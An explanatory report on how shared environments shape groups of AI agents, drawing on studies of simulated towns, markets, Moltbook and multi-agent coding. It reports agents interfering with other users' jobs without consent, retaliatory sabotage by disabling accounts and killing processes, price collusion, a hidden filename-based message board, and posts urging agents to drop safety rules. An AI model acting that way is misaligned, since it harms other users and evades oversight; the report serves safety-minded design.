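# Designing shared environments for AI agents: useful group behaviour, security and accountability

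## What a shared environment for AI agents consists of

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out a task over many steps. Firms and individuals now run many agents at once, often in a shared environment, such as the same codebase, calendar, budget or message board. How the agents behave as a group depends partly on their models and partly on what each agent can read and act on, how often it runs, and what happens after it breaks a rule.

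### Agents, environments and channels

An agent, unlike a chatbot, works in a loop. The model plans a step, acts through a tool (such as a web search, a file edit or an email), observes the result and repeats until it finishes or something stops it. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count a system as an agent only if it has this loop.

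The model itself only takes in and produces text or other data. A surrounding program, which engineers call the harness, turns the model's output into actions and the results back into input. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. The harness matters to anyone designing an environment because an agent can respond only to what the harness passes to the model.

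The environment is everything the agents share: message channels, files, memory, tools, schedule, rules and the infrastructure beneath them. A channel is any route by which one agent's output can affect another agent, whether or not the designer intended it. Agents interact by sending messages and by changing surroundings that other agents use. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) includes both routes in its formal definition of a multi-agent system.

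Agents can communicate a lot through indirect channels. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) describes a simulated clinic in which each patient had a separate agent and the agents competed for places in a full calendar. In one version, the agents had no messaging tool but could still read and write notes in the patients' records. For four of the five models, these "silent" teams did at least as well as the teams that could send messages. Agents can also create channels that nobody planned. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson) recounts how OpenAI's agents, during an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2026, made a hidden message board out of filenames in an internal package manager.

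Agents need a channel between them to act as a group. If a firm gives a hundred agents a separate file each and no way to see one another's work, one agent's mistake stays in its own file, although all hundred may make the same mistake because they share a model (a correlated failure). Once the agents have a channel, each one's next step can depend on what another has just done, and the group can develop patterns that nobody specified for any single agent (emergent behaviour). Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes both arrangements in a search for software vulnerabilities. Some agents worked alone on stretches of code that researchers had assigned to them, while another 45 shared a forum. The agents with the forum built tools for themselves and, despite their identical prompts, began to specialise in particular types of flaw.

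### From simulated towns to company software

The best-known early example is a simulated town. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, placed 25 agents in Smallville, a world in the style of the computer game The Sims, and gave one of them the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Two game days later 13 agents knew about the party, and five of the twelve invited guests turned up. The following year the company Altera.AL ran groups of ten to more than a thousand agents in the game Minecraft for *Project Sid* (2024), where agents took up trades, paid taxes and spread a joke religion. (The largest runs overloaded the game server, so the findings on religion come from a single run with 500 agents.)

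One test in *Project Sid* comes close to isolating the effect of interaction. Thirty agents with the same personality and goal took on different roles, including farmer, miner and guard. When the researchers removed the module that agents used to form a picture of one another, the roles became uniform and did not last. The measurement is weak because a language model assigned the role labels from the agents' own stated goals, but the agents' actions broadly matched the labels.

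Firms in 2026 use agents widely but deliberately connect them much less often. Drawing on conversations with companies in the middle of the year, Reid and colleagues found that internal agents mostly help staff with code, research or scheduling, and may interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases. Many shared environments therefore exist without anyone having planned them. Some customer-facing systems pass a query from one narrow agent to the next, often with only one agent active at a time.

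In software development, *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini, at Anthropic, set 16 agents to work on one codebase. After nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 in usage costs, they had produced a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run, and it could build a working version of Linux. Private users also run general-purpose agents such as OpenClaw, and these have started to use firms' services as customers, so a firm's environment can contain agents that the firm never installed.

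### What a designer can set

The designer of a shared environment sets eight parts: which agents read which others, memory, the ranking of content, the wake-up schedule, tools, permissions, rules and records. Each part has a default setting, which applies even if nobody thought about it.

A contact list, a procedure or distance can determine whose output each agent sees. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated consultancy in which each agent emailed the agents on its contact list, and a software team whose coding agents communicated only by approving or rejecting one another's work. In Smallville, the game server sent each agent information about whatever was within a preset visual range. These arrangements do not always have much effect. When Shen and colleagues changed the connections between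 agents in the consultancy, the scores of its proposals barely differed.

Memory is what an agent keeps from one session to the next. A language model retains nothing between calls, so the harness has to store earlier events and feed them back in. In Smallville, each agent had a diary written in ordinary sentences. An agent called Abigail Chen described an acquaintance in detail when it had access to its diary, but denied knowing him when it didn't.

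A diary or a message board soon grows longer than a model can usefully take in at once, so the environment has to rank the entries and choose which to show. Smallville scored memories by relevance, recency and importance. Two boards with the same posts can show readers different posts first if one sorts by newest and the other by most popular.

The wake-up schedule determines whether each agent runs at set intervals, whenever a message arrives, or continuously. It also determines how quickly one agent's output reaches the others and how long a person has to notice a problem before the next agent acts on it.

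Tools determine which actions agents can take, and permissions determine which agents may take them and on what. In another of the environments that Paliskara and colleagues built, researchers' agents shared one overnight computing budget. A tool let agents stop or shrink running jobs, and nothing restricted agents to their own users' jobs. Agents built on some GPT and Qwen models interfered with other users' jobs without consent roughly four to seven times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall than runs of the same scenario without it, which complicates the case for simply restricting agents to their own users' jobs.

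Rules can be written prohibitions or duties in an agent's instructions, or gates, which are software checks that block an action unless certain conditions hold. The tax experiment in *Project Sid* used a written rule. Agents in Minecraft paid about 20% of their goods into a common chest, as their constitution required. In one run, they voted to lower the rate to between 5% and 10%, and payments fell to 9%. Payments did not change in control runs where the researchers kept the constitution fixed. Agents can evidently follow a written rule and adjust when it changes, but a tax on Minecraft goods is a weak test of whether they obey rules.

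Records are what the environment stores about actions and messages so that someone can later establish what happened. Park and colleagues recommended that platforms log their agents' inputs and outputs to deter misuse. Recording a group's activity is harder than keeping one log per agent because, as Reid and colleagues point out, the reasons for an outcome may be scattered across several agents' contexts, so that no single record contains them all.

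### Why safe agents need not form a safe group

Careful testing of each agent may not make the group safe. Shen and colleagues gave the same tasks to a model working alone and to a team of agents built on that model. Ten of the twelve tasks came from cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. The teams met the business goals better than the model did alone, but followed the developer's published behaviour guidelines less closely.

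One cause was that when an agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and passed the work among themselves. Yet refusals account for only about a fifth of the gap found with Claude Opus 4.1. Among proposals that engaged with the task, those from the lone agent still scored 2.27 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale. Shen and colleagues point to the division of labour to explain much of the rest, because an agent that works on a narrow piece of the problem tends to drop constraints that apply to the whole. The researchers picked tasks in which profit conflicted with ethical conduct, and they claim only that a group can behave less ethically than a lone agent in such cases, which is enough to show that safe behaviour in a single agent does not guarantee safe behaviour in a group.

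*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is the usual source of terms for group failures. It sorts them into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, based on whether the agents have the same goal and whether their cooperation is desirable.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to work together. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The researchers built in the clash, so these figures don't measure how common such clashes are, but they show that two agents can block the road even when each follows a sensible rule.

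More capable models may outgrow much of this, as Hammond and colleagues expect. When Anthropic had 80 agents build a game together, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes, respectively, and merged few of them. Agents running on newer models merged most of theirs, though those on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so largely by avoiding one another's files.

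Conflict happens when agents with different goals reach one outcome even though another possible outcome would have left at least one of them better off and none worse off. Making agents loyal doesn't prevent this, because each is loyal to a different user or instruction. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. Each instruction would have been harmless on its own, but with every model in the trial, the agents soon concluded that the others were sabotaging them on purpose and began sabotaging them back, including by disabling accounts and running scripts that killed rival processes.

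Collusion is cooperation that harms people outside the group. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted to collude. Those programs were much simpler than language models. In a later market game at Anthropic, three to eight language-model agents each had the task of maximising their own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched one another's prices to the penny through the public listings board when every direct channel was removed.

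The lapses of the consultancy teams that Shen and colleagues studied do not fit neatly into any of these three categories, because the teams had one goal, pursued it well and hid nothing. The remedies can also conflict. Anderson warns that training agents to defer to a group makes collusion easier, while training them to stick to their own task under outside pressure may make them more stubborn and more prone to conflict. For now, the practical advice is to test agents as a group. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that those who deploy agents look for behaviour that emerges from interaction, even when every agent has passed its own safety evaluation.

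### An example: a firm's purchasing environment

Consider a firm that hands its routine purchasing to three agents.

| Agent | What its own tools allow |
|---|---|
| Reader | Read suppliers' websites and incoming email |
| Records | Open the firm's contracts and budgets |
| Buyer | Send orders and email |

All three agents read and write to one shared board. Each keeps a memory between sessions and wakes every 30 minutes. On an ordinary morning, Reader might post at 9:00 that a supplier has cut the price of printer paper. At 9:30, Records sees the post and adds the terms of the current contract and the remaining budget. At 10:00, Buyer sees both posts and places the order.

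The firm divided the tools this way so that no single agent would have all three of private data, text from outsiders and a way to send things out, a combination that the programmer Simon Willison named the lethal trifecta. The firm kept the software's default settings for much of the rest, including the order in which the board shows its posts and how long it keeps them. It governs all three agents but not its suppliers, and some of the emails that Reader opens may come from agents too.

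## How default settings shape what groups of agents do

Default settings like those the purchasing firm left in place can determine whether agents divide up their work or interfere with each other's, even when every agent has the same model and instructions. Most of the evidence comes from small experiments, and some from Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in January 2026, where researchers could only observe.

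### Starting at the same moment

When agents start together, each gets the same instructions and finds the same empty workspace. In an early version of its game-building experiment, Anthropic started 30 agents at once, all running the same model. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) named "mvp-game-loop". A shared repository can hold only one branch with that name, so 17 of the 18 would have had to build on another agent's branch or pick a new name.

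Models choose their words partly at random, which is probably why the other 12 agents did something else. But the variety is small. When Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction without suggesting a subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

Anthropic's explanation is that agents differ only in their context (the text they have in view), their harness and their model. A small change to any of these could keep them from independently choosing the same name. If one agent starts a minute early, the next will find "mvp-game-loop" already in the repository and can join it or choose another name. If each agent has its own part of the game to build, the same reasoning leads to different names. Agents running a second model would tend towards different names, but if half the agents used each model, the group might just converge on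 two names.

Giving agents a way to talk may not be enough to make them choose different projects. When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself, although they could have messaged one another first.

*DPBench* (2026) uses a classic puzzle to compare agents acting simultaneously with agents taking turns. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair, and each needs two forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, nobody can eat and the group is deadlocked. When five agents had to act simultaneously without talking, they deadlocked in 25% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they took turns, four of the six systems tested never deadlocked. A single round of messages just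 before acting made no measurable difference.

Reasoning alike helps agents when they need to reach the same answer. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) tested agents that had to settle, without talking, which of them would take a disputed goal. With five of the seven models, the agents agreed in the first round on more than 90% of conflicts. Agents run into trouble when they wrongly assume that others share their rule. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), strong models relied on arbitrary conventions that their partners did not share. Smaller models, such as Grok 4.1 Fast, made this mistake more often when they reasoned more.

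### How often agents wake

If the purchasing firm woke its three agents ten minutes apart instead of all on the half-hour, an order would follow a price cut after 20 minutes rather than an hour. But a person would then have only 20 minutes to catch a mistake.

Some environments let agents decide how often to make requests. Anthropic had agents manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, 2.4 million requests led to 117 accepted jobs. Asking more often makes sense for one agent if the others ask less, but it fails once they all do it.

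Staggering the start would do little here, because the requests never stop. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on a protocol, but expects the result to depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model collaborates. A designer could instead limit how often each agent may send requests.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) explains why similar reasoning can overload a shared resource. Suppose 100 agents share a service with room for 60. If each independently has a 60% chance of using it, demand averages 60 and usually stays between 50 and 70. If the agents instead reason alike from the same record of past crowding, their choices become correlated. For N agents, a probability p and a correlation r between any two of them, the variance of demand is Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]. Even a correlation of 0.1 more than triples the spread, so demand can range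 from about 28 to 92.

Moltbook is a site resembling Reddit where agents post, comment, mention one another and upvote. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents. Moltbook gives each agent a file with instructions to wait at least four hours between visits. At each visit, or "heartbeat", the agent reads what the site shows it, decides whether to post or comment, and goes dormant again. A separate mechanism lets it respond at once when another agent mentions it.

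With thousands of agents running on their own schedules, some agent is always active. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents in the Wild* that the median time to a first comment was 16 seconds, although over half of all posts got no comment. Few exchanges went further, as 88.8% of comments replied directly to a post and only 4.1% of the connections between agents ran in both directions. The schedule may be part of the reason, because at the late-January peak of about 43,000 posts a day, about 7,000 new posts would have appeared before an agent's next heartbeat.

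### What each agent sees

The feed largely determined which agents met on Moltbook. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) examined 67,836 first contacts between agents and found that 85.9% were comments on new posts with fewer than ten upvotes, while 0.8% were direct mentions.

The platform also suggested what to write about. The file that set the heartbeat invited agents to "share something you helped your human with today". The phrase "my human" and its variants appeared in 17.2% of posts made before a security breach took the site offline. Someone who read only the posts could easily have mistaken this for a custom the agents invented. Posts on the suggested topics averaged 38 upvotes, compared with 8 for the rest.

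Showing agents more options can make their choices worse. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft. Each customer's agent searches for restaurants or contractors, messages their agents, receives offers and pays for one. The researchers scored each purchase by its value to the customer minus the price, and counted the value only if the order met every requirement.

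In a market with 300 restaurants, showing 100 search results instead of three reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

### Ranking and the order of offers

In Magentic Marketplace, the order of a list had a very different effect from the order in which messages arrived. When a search returned three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Only a small model, Qwen3-4B, showed a severe bias, picking the third restaurant 57.1% of the time.

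When offers arrived one after another, every model strongly favoured the first. The first offer won between 60% and 100% of the time, while the third rarely won. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, although it was 4.5 times in the mildest case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors. They suspect that the agents took the first acceptable offer without comparing it with the others.

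Accepting the first offer does no harm if all the offers are equally good. But if a better one is still on its way, the customer loses, and businesses gain more by replying quickly than by improving their price. This could also explain why long search results do damage, since an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to receive a poor offer first.

A designer could hold all offers until a deadline and then show them together. Bansal and colleagues did not report a test of this, but the stronger models chose evenly from search lists, which suggests they would compare offers if they saw them side by side. The models in the study are more than a year old, and newer ones may be less likely to accept the first offer.

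Ranking posts by votes creates a feedback loop, because a post that rises gets more readers and so more votes. Agents may also copy what succeeds. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites evidence that they shift their content towards patterns that earn upvotes. Anyone who can fake votes can therefore choose what spreads.

### Memory

Memory lets a group settle on a rule that nobody proposed. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired agents at random from a group of 24. Each agent in a pair picked one of ten letters without conferring. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. The instructions did not mention a group, and each agent could see only its own last five rounds.

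Whole groups still converged on a single letter, by about the 15th round with three of the four models. Groups of 200 also converged. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents that had matched their partner in the first round repeated their letter 99.4% of the time, and those that had failed to match switched to their partner's letter 97.3% of the time. So once a letter becomes slightly more common, it is more likely to produce the next match, and it spreads until the other disappears.

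The group can also acquire a preference that its members lack at the start. With an empty memory, Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time, which is not statistically different from chance, so a developer who tested single agents this way would have found no bias. By the third round, they chose M 56.3% of the time because they treated mirror-image histories differently. Agents that had played M and then Q, and missed both times, returned to M in 85% of cases, while those that had missed with Q and then M returned to Q in only 45%.

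Agreeing on a letter is harmless, and the experiment does not show that groups settle as easily on conventions that matter. But if a firm's agents remember which supplier worked last time, they could similarly settle on one supplier just because it worked early on.

### Agents and owners on Moltbook

In its first days, Moltbook became famous for agents that seemed to discuss their own consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and wrote manifestos against humanity. Li used the agents' heartbeat schedule to estimate how much of this they did without prompting from their owners. An agent following its schedule should post at fairly even intervals, but its owner can prompt it to post at any time.

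Li measured how uneven the intervals were using the coefficient of variation, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. Intervals of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours give a ratio of about 0.2, while intervals of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 17 and 1 hours have the same mean but give a ratio well above 1. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest fell in between.

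Li then looked for the first account to post each of six viral themes and compared how common each theme was before the security breach and after the site restarted.

| Theme | Timing of the first account | Fall in share of posts after the restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human origin |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human origin |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human origin |
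| Hostility to humans | In between | 7.2-fold | Human origin |
| "My human" | Unclassified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Unclassified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

None of the six began with a clearly autonomous account, which weakens the popular view of Moltbook as a society that arose by itself. But the method is too weak to show that humans drove most of the activity. An agent decides at each heartbeat whether to post. If it posts at random on a fixed share p of its heartbeats, its ratio is √(1 − p), which falls below 0.5 only when it posts on more than three-quarters of them. An agent that posts on one heartbeat in ten without any human involvement would score about 0.95 and fall in the middle group.

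The 44-hour shutdown after the breach could distort the scores further. An agent with 19 gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours scores about 1.45, so Li's threshold would class it as human-influenced unless the calculation excluded the shutdown.

The supporting evidence also weakened as the data grew. In the earlier version of Li's study, with 22,020 agents, irregular accounts were more likely to post promotional content and to have owners with no followers on Twitter. With 55,932 agents, the content and ownership measures no longer matched the timing, which left the shutdown as the main check. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart were irregular, and concludes that people had to reconnect their agents by hand. But Li also reports an unusually high autonomous share, 47.9%, over the first few days after the restart, and explains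 this by saying that heartbeat agents did not need reconnecting, which contradicts the first explanation.

Zhang and colleagues studied 27,269 agents over nine days, covering much of the same period, and reached a different conclusion about where the site's culture came from. They report that agents spontaneously developed governance, economies and organised religion within three to five days. They found 99,952 mentions of governance and 50 communities devoted to religion, including Crustafarianism, which had 153 posts, five tenets and a lobster god.

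Li traces Crustafarianism to a post from an irregular account that advertised 63 remaining "Prophet seats", and reads it as a human joke. The governance figure comes from a keyword search, so it shows only that agents wrote about government. Zhang and colleagues also found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, and took this as a sign that people ran most agents interactively. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that institutions arose spontaneously.

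The studies' findings on hostile content also conflict. Zhang and colleagues report that posts containing attacks, such as calls for agents to abandon their safety rules, scored an average of 309 points, compared with 51 for ordinary posts. They conclude that the site's ranking amplified the attacks. Yet three of the four highest-scoring posts on the site came from accounts that Li identifies as part of a coordinated bot farm. Those three accounts and a fourth wrote 32.4% of the comments in Li's initial data, nearly all on a single day. Another post included working code that exploited a flaw in the voting system by sending 50 votes at once.

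A few inflated scores could account for the whole difference. Attacks made up about 4% of all content. If they made up the same share of posts, a single post with 730,000 points would raise the attack average by about 130, and two would raise it by more than the whole difference. Two of the bot-farm posts scored above 700,000. The figures are therefore weak evidence about whether agents prefer hostile content.

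Both studies found that the conversations were shallow. Li found that 1.09% of connections ran both ways, compared with 4.1% in the larger network that Zhang and colleagues mapped. Li puts the usual figure for human social networks at 20% to 30%.

### Separating the setting from the model

To separate the effect of a default from the effect of the model, a researcher has to change one and keep the other fixed. In *DPBench*, the schedule affected deadlock independently of the model, since having agents take turns removed it for several models, but deadlock rates under simultaneous play also varied widely by model. In Magentic Marketplace, a better model was enough to fix the bias towards list position, but every model tested was biased towards the first offer, so correcting that bias calls for a change to the market's rules.

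All four models converged on a convention, but the letter favoured and the strength of the result varied by model. Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always played the rival letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn a settled convention ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and the letter.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that even the convergence may come from the models' training. They showed the instructions to a range of models and asked what the set-up resembled. Most of the models' answers identified a coordination game and gave repeating the same choice as the best move after a match, and many predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation's code narrows an agent's options to the last letter that matched, which makes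 later matches more likely.

In their *Reply*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defend the narrowing rule as a standard part of such experiments and point out that every model they asked described the game as having one partner. If agents had kept the first letter that worked, different pairs would have stuck with different letters and the group would never have agreed. Knowledge from training also cannot easily explain why a group overturns a settled convention.

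The reply is convincing about the group's bias and tipping points, which single agents do not show. It is less convincing about convergence, since agents could well have learned in training to repeat what works and to copy a partner after a failure. A designer has to plan for the result in either case, because changing the agents' memory or how they are paired can alter what a group settles on, even if the habit came from training.

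There is no such comparison for Moltbook. After the restart, 87.7% of new connections still came through new posts, which Li takes as a sign that agents inherently interact this way. But the site still ran on a feed and a heartbeat, so the environment could explain the pattern equally well. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to run the same agents on a site with a different feed or a shorter heartbeat.

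The purchasing firm can run a small version of that test by replaying one morning's supplier emails in several orders and checking whether Buyer chooses the best price or the earliest message. If Buyer keeps choosing the earliest message, the firm can repeat the test with another model, and then with the original model and a rule that holds all offers until noon.

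## When agents working together achieve more than agents working apart

Letting agents interact is useful only if the group achieves more than the same agents would have achieved separately with the same resources. Researchers usually measure these resources in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Forty agents will almost always find more than a single agent does because they use more tokens, so a fair test keeps the model and the total number of tokens fixed and changes only whether the agents can interact.

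### Searching for software flaws

Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities, in which 45 agents shared a forum while others worked alone on assigned code, comes near this standard. The agents with the forum searched 15 open-source projects and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and valid. With Claude Mythos Preview, the two methods gave these results:

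| | Agents with a forum | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |

By this count, the forum agents were three times as productive. But about half of the flaws they found lay outside the projects' core directories, the only places the independent agents were told to look. Excluding those flaws, the forum agents found about 133, or 4.9 per million tokens, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable. Some of the remaining gap may be chance, since the independent agents found so few flaws. But the lower figure still includes the tokens the forum agents spent outside the core directories, which lowers their rate.

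Much of the advantage therefore came from the freedom to look wherever flaws were easy to find. Independent agents might have gained as much from the same freedom, or they might all have searched the same files because they were identical. To find out, Anthropic would need to test a third group of agents that could search anywhere but couldn't communicate.

The forum agents found 254 flaws that the independent agents missed, while the independent agents found nine that the forum agents missed, or 1.4 per million tokens. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. Anthropic takes this small overlap as a sign that the methods complement each other, but it was mainly the forum search that added to the other's results. Since the forum agents kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate, they would probably have found more than nine with the 6.5 million tokens the independent agents used.

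The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many flaws remain. The forum agents found 12 of the independent agents' 21 flaws, or 57%. If they caught the same share of all the flaws in the core directories, there were about 230, of which the two searches together found about 140. The real total is probably higher, because flaws that are easy to find are more likely to turn up in both searches.

### Building a game

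If one agent misses a flaw, the others can carry on. Results were worse when agents built a single program and depended on one another's work. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for the web, and tracked what share of their proposed code changes made it into the shared version. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, that share fell steeply as the group grew, because changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them.

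Agents can also merge most of their changes by avoiding one another's files, as some newer models did, so Anthropic measured code sharing too. This is the share of code in an agent's files that other agents wrote, with more weight given to files where the agent wrote a larger share. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores 0.18, while one that wrote half of each scores 0.5. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the trial, both scored relatively high and merged a high share of its changes.

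Telling the agents how to organise themselves made little difference. One prompt told them to form teams for jobs such as programming, art direction and play-testing, and another made one agent the chief executive. Under every prompt the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and speeds that didn't suit people. The agents could see whether a change had merged, but they had no comparable test of whether the game was fun. Carlini's agents had an easier target because they could test whether their compiler built Linux.

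### Deciding whom to believe

Agents that rely on one another's reports also have to decide which to believe. In one experiment, Anthropic had an agent make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using only reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and because the scouts' reports overlapped, its lies would eventually contradict the others. Nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. At higher lying rates, Claude Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

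A second experiment split the decisive facts among four agents, which discussed a choice between two options and then voted. For example, all four might know that one job candidate has an excellent degree, while each also knows a different reason to prefer the other candidate. The shared fact favours the wrong candidate, so the agents get the right answer only if they mention their private facts and take one another's seriously. Groups running Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from choosing at random. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

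Making agents more sceptical would help in the first experiment and hurt in the second. A scout that contradicts the others is probably lying, but an agent with a fact that nobody else has may be the only one that can correct the group. An agent that discounts every claim made by only one other agent will avoid the lies but miss the decisive facts, and giving such claims more weight will lead it to accept more of both.

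The difference is that other scouts can see part of what the liar reports on, so each contradiction worsens its record, whereas a fact known to only one agent contradicts no other agent's report. Anthropic points out that people handle this with institutions such as reputation, courts and peer review, which agents lack. An environment could supply simple versions of these by showing how often other sources have contradicted each agent, and by having agents post everything they know before any of them states a preference.

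Even honest agents perform worse when they have to pool what they know. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) tested 11 models in pairs, with each agent seeing only part of a problem, and the pairs did worse than one agent that saw all of it. Performance suffered throughout the conversation, as the agents established the facts, asked for missing ones, combined them and worked out the answer. Some agents also made up facts that neither partner had stated.

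### Why one agent is sometimes enough

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain this loss with a result from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a lone agent has in view, and M the messages that a team produces from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The reason is simple. An agent that has C could always write the messages itself and then answer from those, so having only the messages can never be an advantage.

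Tran and Kiela gave lone agents and teams the same budget of thinking tokens (those used for reasoning before the answer) on questions that require several facts in sequence. They tried five kinds of team, including debates and chains of specialists. The lone agent matched or beat the teams at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning. At 500 tokens, the lone agent averaged 39% accuracy, compared with 38% for the best kind of team.

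The inequality assumes that a lone agent can fit all the information in its context and use it well. Models use long or cluttered contexts less reliably, so a team that filters the material first may do better. The assumption also fails when agents have to gather information themselves, as in the vulnerability search, where no single context could have held all 15 projects.

### Which tasks gain from more agents

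In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared lone agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, all with matched computing budgets. On average, teams did no better than lone agents, but the results varied greatly across combinations.

| Task | Lone agent's success | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
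| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The financial tasks were easy to divide among agents. One could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. Crafting an item in Minecraft, by contrast, takes a few steps that depend on one another. When a team of agents divided that work, with one handling the recipe and another the inventory, it used up its budget discussing a task that a single agent finished in three turns.

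The purchasing firm's routine orders look more like the Minecraft task, because Reader, Records and Buyer work in sequence, each relying on the previous agent's result. The firm divides the work for security, and should not expect three agents to buy paper better than one would.

Kim and colleagues also propose that teams stop helping once a lone agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, but this is a rule of thumb at best. It is plausible because there is less left to gain, and 15 of 16 later combinations of model and benchmark fitted it. But teams did slightly better than lone agents on office tasks, where lone agents succeeded 62.9% of the time. The 260 results also come from only six benchmarks, and the statistical term that defines the threshold was no longer significant when the researchers accounted for this.

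A team's structure affects how far its mistakes spread. Kim and colleagues used the agents' logs to estimate how much extra work errors caused, compared with a lone agent.

| Arrangement | How the agents work | Extra turns | Error multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Work apart; a final step joins their answers without comparing them | 58% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Debate until they agree | 263% | 7.8 |
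| Hybrid | Report to a coordinator and also talk to one another | 515% | 5.1 |
| Centralised | Report to a coordinator that checks their work | 285% | 4.4 |

Teams' overall failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of lone agents, so these factors do not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. The factors also did not predict success once the researchers accounted for other aspects of coordination. The table does support having someone check the work before combining it. Independent agents overlooked something already established at a rate of 24.1%, compared with 8.3% for centralised teams. Adding more conversation to a team with a coordinator seems to cause more misunderstandings and clashes between agents, which rose from 1.8% in centralised teams to 12.4% in hybrid ones.

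### How large a team should be

Later studies suggest that adding agents stops helping once a team reaches a modest size. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that performance tends to rise and then fall as teams grow, while token use increases with the square of the number of agents. Performance fell most on logic problems, where one Llama model's accuracy dropped by 27% between one agent and eight. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent in web development was lowest with about eight agents, although this does not measure the quality of the software.

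Mixing models helps with some kinds of task. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) tested teams of up to 30 agents. On tasks where one member's correct answer is enough, mixed teams beat their average member but not their best one. On rough numerical estimates, where one agent's error can offset another's, a team of five small models outperformed its members.

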